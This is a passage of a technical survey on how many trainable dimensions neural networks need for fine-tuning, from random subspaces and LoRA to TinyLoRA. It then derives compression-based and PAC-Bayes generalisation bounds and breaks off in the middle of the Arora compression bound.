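In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that the weights of networks with the same architecture converge to a shared subspace in each layer, largely regardless of task, data or starting point. They find this subspace by collecting the corresponding weight matrices from many models, subtracting an average and keeping the directions that account for most of the remaining variation.

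They applied this to more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers and 500 LoRA updates to one language model. Their main test is to project a model's weights onto the shared subspace and see whether it still works:

| Models | Original accuracy | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers used to find the subspace | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Five other vision transformers | 91.3% | 87.8% |
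| ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, on unseen tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

The vision transformers keep 16 directions per layer, but describing a model takes many more than 16 numbers because each network has many weight matrices. Reducing a 768 by 768 matrix to 16 directions on one side leaves 12,288 coefficients, and reducing it on both sides leaves 256.

As a control, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt the LoRA updates from the leftover directions, and performance was far worse. This control is weak because the leftover directions contain less of the variation by construction. The 500 LoRA updates may also be similar partly because they all start from the same pretrained model. The ResNet-50 test avoids this problem but involves only nine networks. Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments to separate the possible causes for future work, and they state that their theoretical analysis does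 not prove that a shared subspace exists. They suggest that a shared subspace could help explain generalisation, but successful reconstruction does not establish this.

A shared subspace does reduce how many numbers must be counted for a new task. Kaushik and colleagues extracted one from existing models that had not seen the new task's data, then trained only the coefficients. With about 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 86 million, a vision transformer reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for full training. The gap was larger on a dataset of flowers, where accuracy was 90.1% compared with 98.8%. The basis itself contains many numbers, but because it was fixed before training on the new task began, it can count as part of the decoding method, just like a random basis. Only the coefficients then need to be counted for the new task.

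## Why do pretrained models need so few dimensions to learn a new task?

A pretrained model already has most of the abilities that a new task requires, so fine-tuning only has to change it slightly. Language models with hundreds of millions of parameters can learn some tasks in a random subspace of a few hundred dimensions, fewer than most networks need to learn handwritten digits from scratch. Researchers have since reported success with as few as 13 trainable parameters. The smallest of these figures are hard to interpret because some of the models were nearly as good before fine-tuning.

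### A few hundred dimensions for a language task

Aghajanyan and colleagues were the first to apply Li and colleagues' method to pretrained language models. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that learn from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. They then trained the models to judge either whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC, with about 3,700 training examples) or whether two questions do (QQP, with about 363,000).

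For each model and dataset, they trained in 100 subspaces of 10 to 10,000 dimensions. Classification requires a small new output layer with random initial weights. They included its parameters in the subspace, so $d$ counts everything that training can change. The table gives $d_{90}$ for plain random subspaces and for SAID, the variant with a trainable scale for each layer.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, SAID | QQP, plain | QQP, SAID |
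|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

For RoBERTa-Large, 207 dimensions is fewer than one for every million parameters. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient on yes-or-no tasks, because guessing already gives about 50% accuracy if the two answers are equally common. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, subspace training needs 81% to meet the threshold, which is 78% of the way from guessing to ordinary fine-tuning.

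### The dimension falls during pretraining

To find out whether pretraining causes the low values, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, they used SAID to measure $d_{90}$ on six datasets. $d_{90}$ fell steadily on all six, although the model was not pretrained on any of them. Easier tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews, had lower values throughout than ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

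The 90% threshold is relative, so the target probably became stricter as pretraining improved the model, yet the dimension still fell. Some curves start late because the earliest checkpoints could not learn the task at all, or because subspace training was unstable.

Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found a strong downward trend with parameter count across models from eight families on MRPC, and the same trend on other datasets. But the families also differ in their pretraining methods and data, and among models with about 100 million parameters, pretraining method made a large difference to intrinsic dimension. A clean test would require pretraining one model at many sizes in the same way, which they did not have the resources to do.

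Comparisons within a family give some support for the trend. In the table above, the large version has a lower $d_{90}$ than the base version in seven of eight cases. The exception is BERT on MRPC with plain subspaces, where the value rises from 1,861 to 2,493.

In networks trained from scratch, by contrast, adding parameters left the dimension roughly constant or increased it. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as learning a way to compress language tasks, so the more a model already represents, the less it needs specified for each new task.

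### From random subspaces to LoRA

These measurements helped inspire LoRA. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021, reasoning that if fine-tuning needs few dimensions, the change to each weight matrix might also have a low rank.

Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a Llama model with 8 billion, so its success does not show that a few hundred would be enough.

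Which parameters are trained also matters. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* describes an attempt to fine-tune only the weights of largest magnitude, which include a few "super weights" whose removal severely damages the model. Before fine-tuning, the language model OLMo-1B scored 60.65% on a science test with four options per question. Training the 4,096 largest weights reduced accuracy to 26.3%, about chance, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64.18%. A small number of trainable parameters is therefore enough only if they allow suitable changes to the model. Random projections and LoRA spread each change over whole layers, which may be why they avoid this failure.

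### How TinyLoRA works

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced LoRA to a handful of numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on an earlier variant called LoRA-XS, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$. They describe the $r$ input directions that $W$ amplifies most, the output directions it sends them to, and the strength of the amplification. All three stay fixed. LoRA-XS trains only $R$, a small $r \times r$ matrix that recombines these directions. TinyLoRA goes further and builds $R$ from fixed random matrices $P_i$,

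$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i,$$

so that only the $u$ numbers $v_i$ are trainable. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters has 196 suitable matrices, so one number for each gives 196 in total, and sharing each number among about 15 matrices gives 13. If all the matrices share one number, the whole model has a single trainable parameter.

Morris and colleagues set $r$ to 2 in their main experiments because larger values made the results worse. They suggest that the extra fixed directions make the few trainable numbers harder to optimise.

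*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) points out that every version of TinyLoRA defines a flat subspace that is fixed before training. TinyLoRA's parameter count is therefore much closer than LoRA's to Li and colleagues' $d$. The main difference from Li and colleagues' method is that TinyLoRA's subspace follows the strongest directions of the pretrained weights instead of being drawn evenly from all directions.

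### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school-level word problems, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a written solution word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes several of its own solutions to each problem, and an automatic check rewards those with the correct final answer. The algorithm, GRPO, then raises the probability of solutions that scored above the average for that problem.

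| Trainable numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues explain the difference from reinforcement learning by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains reasoning and many arbitrary choices of wording, and the model has to fit both because the training signal doesn't distinguish them. In reinforcement learning, the only new information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempted solution. Over many attempts, features that affect the reward keep being reinforced, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel.

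Training on GSM8K with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data provides at most 90,000 bits of reward, while thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 208 bits. The argument therefore explains why reinforcement learning could need less capacity than supervised training, but not why 208 bits should be enough.

Much of the reward is also uninformative, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and there are none when all the attempts are right or all are wrong. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems, this happened in 73% of the groups of four attempts early in training.

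*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a report that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even at minimal rank, with a similar explanation based on information. But the experiment by Morris and colleagues changes more than the amount of information, because the model did not write the solutions used for supervised training. They note that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

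*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence that the source of the examples matters. It describes training a LoRA update on only 100 problems to match the output probabilities of a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning. For all four pairs of models tested, the updated model was as accurate on mathematics as the model it imitated. The update had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, or roughly 19 to 34 million for a model with 7 billion. This does not show that imitation would work with only 13 parameters.

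### How much did 13 numbers add?

Morris and colleagues give two different baselines for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. In their text, the model scores 76% before training. In their main results table, it scores 88.2% before training, a figure taken from another group's work, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The same table gives 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model before training.

If the baseline is 76%, training 13 numbers raises accuracy by 15 points and removes more than 60% of the errors. If it is 88.2%, training them adds 3.6 points and removes about 30% of the errors, and the supervised result of 83% becomes a loss of 5 points rather than a gain of 7. With the higher baseline, $d_{90}$ would also be zero, because the model would already exceed 82.5%, which is 90% of the 91.7% accuracy that full training reaches in the table, before any fine-tuning.

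Kulkarni and colleagues measured an even higher baseline. The untrained model scored 91.7% when it always chose the most likely next word, and 90.9% when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. Training between 1 and 16 numbers added at most 0.4 points. They trained on a different set of problems and shared the numbers among matrices differently, so this does not directly contradict the earlier result. But with a baseline this high, a score of 91% on GSM8K is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the 13 numbers.

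Harder problems leave more room for improvement. The next table lists the smallest update Morris and colleagues tested that reached 90% of full training's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which range from GSM8K to competition problems.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest update reaching 90% | Accuracy with that update | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 252 numbers | 45.0% | 48.0% |
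| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 13 numbers | 50.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 100,352 numbers | 55.0% | 59.5% |

The value of 13 again depends on the baseline. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, the untrained 7B Instruct model averaged 51.4% on the same six benchmarks, higher than the 50.1% in the table after training. The two studies used different prompts and grading, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the choice of test conditions seems to affect the score about as much as training the 13 numbers does. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two studies report similar untrained averages, 37.2% and 38.1%. That model needed 100,352 numbers to reach the threshold of about 53.6%, although it already reached 52.8% with 392.

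Morris and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models need smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance on GSM8K, and they suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. The 95% threshold may explain part of this trend, because the scores in their table put the 7B model at 95% of its best result before fine-tuning and the 3B model at 87%.

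### What the small updates change

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for the problems and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* likewise argues that reinforcement learning mostly selects among reasoning patterns the model already has, and does so at the few points in a solution where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

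Pretrained models may need few dimensions to learn a new task because they can already do much of it. The strongest evidence for this comes from Kulkarni and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training. Before any further training, the model solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it picked words at random according to their probabilities, and 88.0% when it always picked the most likely word. Training 16 parameters on other mathematics problems raised the first figure by 14.8 percentage points but the second by only 0.7. The model could already solve most of these problems, and the update mainly made it do so more consistently.

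A small change can also have a large effect if it removes a specific fault. Training two parameters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K from 41.5% to 68.8%, partly because the model stopped repeating itself endlessly, which had spoiled many of its answers.

Still, not all the improvement is superficial. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) broke down the gains on GSM8K from randomly changing the weights of a 3B model. Corrected formatting, such as putting the answer after the required symbol, accounted for 19.0 percentage points, and problems where the original model's answer itself was wrong accounted for another 12.3. The final system combined the votes of 50 altered models, so the 12.3 points do not measure what a single small update can do.

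### Good solutions close to the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola offer a geometric explanation for why small updates work, which is that pretrained weights are surrounded by settings that do better on particular tasks. They add a small random number to every weight and measure how often the model's score $s$ improves by at least a margin $m$. They call this probability the solution density,

$$\delta(m) = \Pr\big[s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big],$$

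where each entry of $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density increased with model size. The same noise per weight moves a larger model further overall, so the trend might look different if the total distance were kept constant.

Most of the improved settings are better at only some tasks. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that changes that helped with one task often hurt others. This is compatible with pretraining having reached a minimum of its own loss, because that loss is an average over many kinds of text, and a point can minimise the average without being the best for any single task.

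They then used random guessing as a training method. It draws up to 5,000 random changes to the pretrained model, keeps the 50 that score best on the training examples, and takes a vote among the 50 resulting models for each answer. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or outperformed standard methods, including GRPO. The comparison favours guessing, since the other methods usually gave only one answer per question. Those methods also improved with voting, and guessing did much worse when it used only the single best change.

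Such a solution is simple in the sense that it takes little information to describe, even though every change affects all the parameters. Identifying one of 5,000 changes takes about 12 bits, and identifying a set of 50 takes about 400.

Random guessing failed for models without pretraining, and for a very small pretrained model. To isolate the cause, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. Near random initial weights, small changes had almost no effect on its predictions. After training on many kinds of curve, small changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a given straight line better than the unchanged network's did. After training only on straight lines, the network already fitted the line almost perfectly, so small changes could barely improve it. Diverse pretraining thus seems to bring the weights close to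 many useful functions, and a model that starts closer to solutions needs fewer random directions to reach one.

### A few steep directions

It is still surprising that random changes help at all in a space with billions of dimensions. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the reward curves strongly in only a few directions and that their number does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. We can see why this would help from the standard approximation for a small random change,

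$$J(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) - J(\theta) \approx \sigma\,\nabla J \cdot \varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\varepsilon^{\top} C\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the reward, $\varepsilon$ is a list of $D$ standard normal random numbers, $\sigma$ sets the size of the change, and $C$ is the negative Hessian of the reward. The first term is positive half the time, and its typical size is $\sigma$ times the length of the gradient, whatever $D$ is. The second term is, on average, a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the curvatures. If only a few directions are curved, this sum stays small even with billions of parameters, and many random changes improve the reward. If every parameter added a similar amount of curvature, the loss would grow with $D$ and outweigh any gain.

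This also helps resolve an apparent disagreement about evolution strategies, the trial-and-error method that Li and colleagues used for control tasks. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that they are ineffective for large language models because a random change is almost perpendicular to any useful direction. With 7.6 billion parameters, the cosine of the angle is typically about 1 in 87,000. But a change that is almost perpendicular to the gradient can still improve the reward if its perpendicular component does little harm. That component can become harmful as it accumulates over many steps.

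Liang and colleagues found that evolution strategies could fine-tune models of up to 7 billion parameters with only about 30 random changes per step, and that the reward often peaked and then declined. The same pattern appears in a simplified model with 16 steep directions and 112 nearly flat ones, because training quickly makes progress along the steep directions while random errors slowly build up along the flat ones.

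*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) reports a stranger case, in which every randomly changed model performs worse than the original, yet combining the changes improves it. The formula allows for this. Suppose the second term lowers every model's score by about 5 points, while the first raises or lowers it by about 1. Every model gets worse, but those that lose least have moved in the right direction, and averaging the changes reveals that direction. So useful directions can exist nearby even where the solution density is close to zero.

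The evidence for the curvature explanation is indirect, because Liang and colleagues did not measure the full Hessian. The explanation is also in tension with Song, Ahn and Yun's finding that small networks trained from scratch make their lasting progress outside the steepest directions. Fine-tuning may be different, but testing this would require a similar experiment on a pretrained model.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) finds that fine-tuning follows low-dimensional paths, but that their subspace shifts as training continues. It leaves open why such helpful changes exist close to a fully trained model's weights, and whether they arise during pretraining or later.

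### Tasks that need more dimensions

The number of dimensions needed depends on the pretrained model as well as the task. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Kulkarni and colleagues found that training up to four parameters changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by at most 1.9 points on either GSM8K or the harder MATH-500. LoRA at rank 32, which trains tens of millions of parameters, raised their GSM8K accuracy by about 19 points. Useful changes to these models therefore exist, but a tiny random subspace apparently doesn't contain them.

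Even for Qwen2.5-7B, small updates fall well short of full LoRA by some measures. When the model sampled words according to their probabilities, training 256 numbers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.5% to 60.4%, while LoRA with 81 million raised it to 72.0%. Other tasks can require far more dimensions. The language model BART needed at least 17 million to learn to summarise news articles.

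Learning new facts should also require many dimensions, because the update has to store whatever the pretrained model cannot predict. A random seven-digit telephone number contains about 23 bits, so 13 trainable parameters of 16 bits each could store at most eight such telephone numbers. Storing a thousand would take at least 1,450 of these parameters, even with perfect coding. In practice, it could take many more. In Li and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels, the trainable parameters held about 37 times as many bits as the labels did.

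Morris and colleagues studied only mathematics and caution that their results may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. Gan and Isola are unsure whether random changes can produce skills far beyond those of the original model. In their experiments, the gains from larger models and more guesses levelled off, so further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained weights.

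### The pretrained model is not counted

The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning describes only the change to the pretrained model. The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC take up 828 bytes at 32 bits each, but reconstructing the classifier also requires the random seed and the pretrained weights, which take up about 1.4 gigabytes.

A complexity measure can leave out the pretrained weights when it is used to judge how well the fine-tuned model will do on new examples of the task, provided the weights were fixed without using the task's data. The weights then belong to the decoding method, like the random seed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relies on this to derive guarantees for language models fine-tuned with TinyLoRA.

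The saving is not always large enough to be useful. At 32 bits each, the 207 numbers for MRPC take 6,624 bits, more than the roughly 3,700 needed to list every yes-or-no label in its training set. Storing the numbers at lower precision could bring the total below that. For QQP, 774 numbers take about 25,000 bits, far fewer than the 363,000 needed to list its labels.

The accounting also fails if the pretraining text contained the task's examples, since the weights could then store some of the answers. Morris and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Qwen does so well on GSM8K with tiny updates. Even without such overlap, a small $d_{90}$ does not explain how the pretrained model generalises from its own training text. Aghajanyan and colleagues expect that a model that makes many tasks easy to describe will itself be complex, in which case some of the complexity has moved from the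 update into the pretrained weights.

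## How does a small dimension become a guarantee about test error?

A small intrinsic dimension gives a guarantee because a model with few coordinates, each stored to limited precision, fits in a short file, and there are few short files. Let $R(h)$ be the true error of a model $h$, which is its error rate over the whole source of examples, and let $\hat R(h)$ be its error rate on $n$ training examples. The results below assume that the training examples are independent draws from that source.

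### From one model to many

Suppose first that someone picks $h$ before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error can fall below the true error by luck:

$$\Pr\big[R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $t = 0.01$, this probability is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

Training picks $h$ after seeing the data, so the inequality does not apply directly to the model it picks. But suppose training has to choose from $M$ models that someone listed in advance. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. So the probability that any model on the list has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $M e^{-2nt^2}$. If we set this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solve for $t$, we find that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model on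 the list satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes the $\ln M$ term to having to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best. The logarithm keeps this term small even when $M$ is large. For a million predictors and a gap of 0.01, the union bound on the probability is 45, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For a gap of 0.02, the bound is about 4 in a trillion.

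If every model on the list fits in a file of $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ models, so $\ln M$ is at most $b \ln 2$.

### A worked example

The table shows the complexity penalty (the square-root term) for the digit classifiers of Li and colleagues, with $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| What the file contains | Bits | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 750 coordinates at 4 bits | 3,000 | 0.14 |
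| 750 coordinates at 32 bits | 24,000 | 0.41 |
| 190,000 coordinates at 32 bits (random labels) | 6,080,000 | 6.5 |
| All 199,210 parameters at 32 bits | 6,374,720 | 6.6 |

To get a guarantee, we add the training error. If the network with 750 coordinates gets 10% of its training images wrong, its true error is at most 51% when we store the coordinates at 32 bits. At 4 bits the bound is 24%, provided that the rounding leaves the training error unchanged. Both bounds are well below the 90% error of random guessing but well above such a network's actual error of about 10%. The bounds in the last two rows are vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1.

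With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is below 1 only if the file is smaller than about 144,000 bits. A term of 0.1 requires a file a hundredth that size, which is less than two bits for each of the 750 coordinates.

The network that memorised random labels would exceed the limit even at one bit per coordinate, where its term is 1.15. But at 32 bits each, its 190,000 coordinates hold about 37 times as many bits as the labels, so they greatly overstate how much it has memorised. The number of coordinates is therefore a poor measure of information unless we also know how precisely each one must be stored.

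Better compression cannot rescue the guarantee for random labels, as Lotfi and colleagues prove by another counting argument. A model that fits the labels is itself a way of storing them, because anyone who has the model and the inputs can read the labels off. There are too few short files to store more than a tiny fraction of all possible labellings. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random labels, the model's description therefore needs at least

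$$B - N - \log_2(1/\delta) - 2$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits in the labels and $N$ is the number still needed to correct the model's predictions. For a perfect and fully confident fit to 50,000 labels, $N$ is zero and $B$ is about 166,000, which is already over the limit of 144,000.

### Shorter descriptions for likelier models

The bound for a finite list charges every model the same price. We can instead give each model a weight $\pi(h)$, called its prior, as long as we fix the weights before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1. Each model then gets its own share of the permitted failure probability, $\delta\,\pi(h)$ instead of $\delta/M$. The shares still add up to at most $\delta$, so the same two steps give

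$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This is an Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. It holds even if the prior is incorrect, but a bad prior makes the guarantee weaker for the models that training tends to find.

McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, proves a version that is tighter when errors are rare:

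$$R(h) \le \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}}\left(\hat R(h) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\Big(\ln\tfrac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)\right) \quad \text{for every } \lambda > \tfrac12.$$

When the training error is zero, the best choice is $\lambda = 1$, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. For 750 coordinates of 4 bits each, this lowers the bound on the true error from 14.4% to 8.3%. With a training error of 10%, the advantage almost disappears.

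Priors and file lengths describe the same thing. If no file in a code is the beginning of another, the file lengths $\ell(h)$ satisfy Kraft's inequality, $\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)} \le 1$, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* We can therefore use $\pi(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$ as a prior, and a model's complexity term, $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, is then its file length times $\ln 2$.

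Lotfi and colleagues use the most general prior of this kind, the universal prior

$$\pi(h) = 2^{-K(h)}/Z,$$

where $K(h)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $h$ and marks its own end, and $Z \le 1$ makes the weights add up to 1. No algorithm can compute $K(h)$ in general, but any actual compressed file gives an upper limit. If the file has $l$ bits, the price $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ is at most $l \ln 2 + 2 \ln l$, where the second part pays for marking the end. For 3,000 bits, marking the end raises the complexity term only from 0.1443 to 0.1449.

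An experimenter who tries many values of $d$ and keeps the best has used the data to choose $d$, so the file must also include $d$. This takes at most $\lceil \log_2 D \rceil$ bits, which is 18 for a network of 199,210 parameters. Recording a choice among eight learning rates takes three more bits.

Because searching over $d$ loosens the guarantee so little, there is no need to use $d_{90}$. The best $d$ for the guarantee is the one with the smallest sum of training error and complexity term. At 4 bits per coordinate, going from 750 to 3,000 coordinates doubles the complexity term from 0.14 to 0.29. This improves the guarantee only if it lowers the training error by more than 14 percentage points, which is impossible for a network that gets only 10% of its training images wrong.

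### Rounding and coding the coordinates

Lotfi and colleagues shorten the file by restricting the coordinates to a few values, called levels. After training in a random subspace, they train further with each coordinate rounded to the nearest level. The gradient of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser cannot use it. They therefore compute the gradient for each coordinate as if the rounding were absent. They also train the levels, using the sum of the gradients for the coordinates that share a level as that level's gradient.

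Some levels are more common than others, and arithmetic coding uses this to save space by spending fewer bits on the common ones. If a fraction $p_j$ of the coordinates is at level $j$, the average cost per coordinate is close to the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$. For $d$ coordinates and $k$ levels, the whole file takes at most

$$\lceil d\,H(p) \rceil + k\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil) + 2$$

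bits. The middle part stores each level as a 16-bit number, along with how often it occurs.

For example, suppose that 750 coordinates use five levels, with half of them at one level and an eighth at each of the other four. The entropy is 2 bits per coordinate, so the coordinates take 1,500 bits, the levels and their frequencies take 130, and the total is 1,632. A fixed-length code would need three bits per coordinate, or 2,250 bits for the coordinates alone. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term for the 1,632-bit file is about 0.11.

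### Why the coordinates need limited precision

Without rounding, $d$ real numbers guarantee nothing, even if $d$ is 1. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) shows how to store a whole dataset in a single number. To store the labels 5, 9 and 2, we write them in binary with four digits each, as 0101, 1001 and 0010, and put them one after another behind the binary point:

$$\alpha = 0.0101\,1001\,0010.$$

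Doubling $\alpha$ moves every binary digit one place to the left. If we double it four times, drop the whole part each time and read off the first four digits, we get 1001, the second label. A function with this one parameter can reproduce 50,000 labels if $\alpha$ has 200,000 binary digits. The Occam bound accounts for this because its complexity term counts all 200,000 digits.

We can keep real-valued coordinates if we assume that the loss changes smoothly, so that their later digits have little effect on it. Suppose that the coordinate vector $w$ has length at most $B$, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that moving $w by a distance $r$ changes the loss on any example by at most $G r$. A grid with spacing $\eta/\sqrt d$ then has a point within a distance $\eta$ of every such $w$, and it needs about $(2B\sqrt d/\eta)^d$ points.

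The bound for a finite list applies to the grid points. Moving from a grid point to a nearby $w$ changes the training loss by at most $G\eta$ and the expected loss on new data by the same amount. With high probability, every $w$ in the allowed region therefore satisfies

$$\text{true loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2G\eta + \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2B\sqrt d/\eta) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is a covering argument, and *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar count. With 750 coordinates, $B = 10$, $G = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the two added terms come to 0.31 for 50,000 examples. If the loss is a thousand times as steep, using a grid a thousand times as fine raises this only to 0.39, because the steepness appears inside a logarithm. The argument applies to the unrounded model, but not directly to the error rate,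 which jumps when the predicted label changes.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds handle real-valued coordinates without a grid, by giving a guarantee for a distribution over models instead of a single one. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let $Q$ be the distribution that training produces and $\pi$ a prior distribution fixed before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the prior:

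$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(h)}{\pi(h)}\right].$$

The derivation has three steps.

1. Write $g(h) = R(h) - \hat R(h)$ for the gap. For any fixed model, the average of $e^{2n g(h)^2}$ over training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$, because large gaps are so rare. The prior does not depend on the data, so averaging over models drawn from $\pi$ as well does not change this limit. A positive quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $e^{2n g(h)^2}$ over the prior is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ for the training set we actually have.
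2. For any function $\varphi$, $\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\varphi}]$. This holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. With $\varphi = 2n g^2$, it limits the average squared gap under $Q$, even though $Q$ depends on the data.
3. The square of the average gap is at most the average of the squared gap.

Together, these steps give a bound that holds for every $Q$ at once:

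$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) state this form in *Bound to Disagree* and credit it to McAllester, with a later improvement by Maurer. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$ from a list, the divergence is $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, and the bound becomes the Occam bound with a small extra term, $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which is about 6 for 50,000 examples.

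When $Q$ is spread out, the divergence depends on how precisely the solution has to be specified. Suppose the prior for a coordinate is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and any value in an interval of width $1/8$ works equally well. If $Q$ is uniform over that interval, the divergence is $\ln 16$, or 4 bits. For 750 such coordinates the total is 3,000 bits, the same as if we had rounded each one to 4 bits. If only one exact value works, the divergence is infinite.

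The same calculation shows how codimension could matter without random subspaces. In an idealised case, the prior is uniform over a $D$-dimensional box, and $Q$ is uniform over the part that solves the task. If that part covers a sixteenth of the box's width along $d_{\text{int}}$ axes and the full width along the rest, the divergence is $d_{\text{int}} \ln 16$, whatever $D$ is. Real solution sets are curved and have no clear edge, so this is only an illustration. The bound also applies only to a network drawn at random from the solution set, whereas gradient descent returns a particular one.

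### The $\sqrt{d/n}$ bound

Aghajanyan and colleagues connect intrinsic dimension to generalisation with a shorter formula, which they take from the general compression argument in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018). Arora and colleagues start with a trained classifier $f$ that may be very complex. They call $f$ compressible if a simpler classifier $g$ matches its score for every label to within $\gamma$ on all the training examples. The simpler classifier has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each. It may also use a "helper string" of any length that does not depend on the training examples, such as a random seed or the starting weights.

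The proof combines two facts. There are only $r^q$ possible versions of $g$, so the union bound keeps the true error of each one close to its training error. And if $f$ gives the correct label a clear enough lead over the others on a training example, $g$ must get that example right too. With high probability, the result is

$$R(g) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q \ln r}{n}}\right),$$

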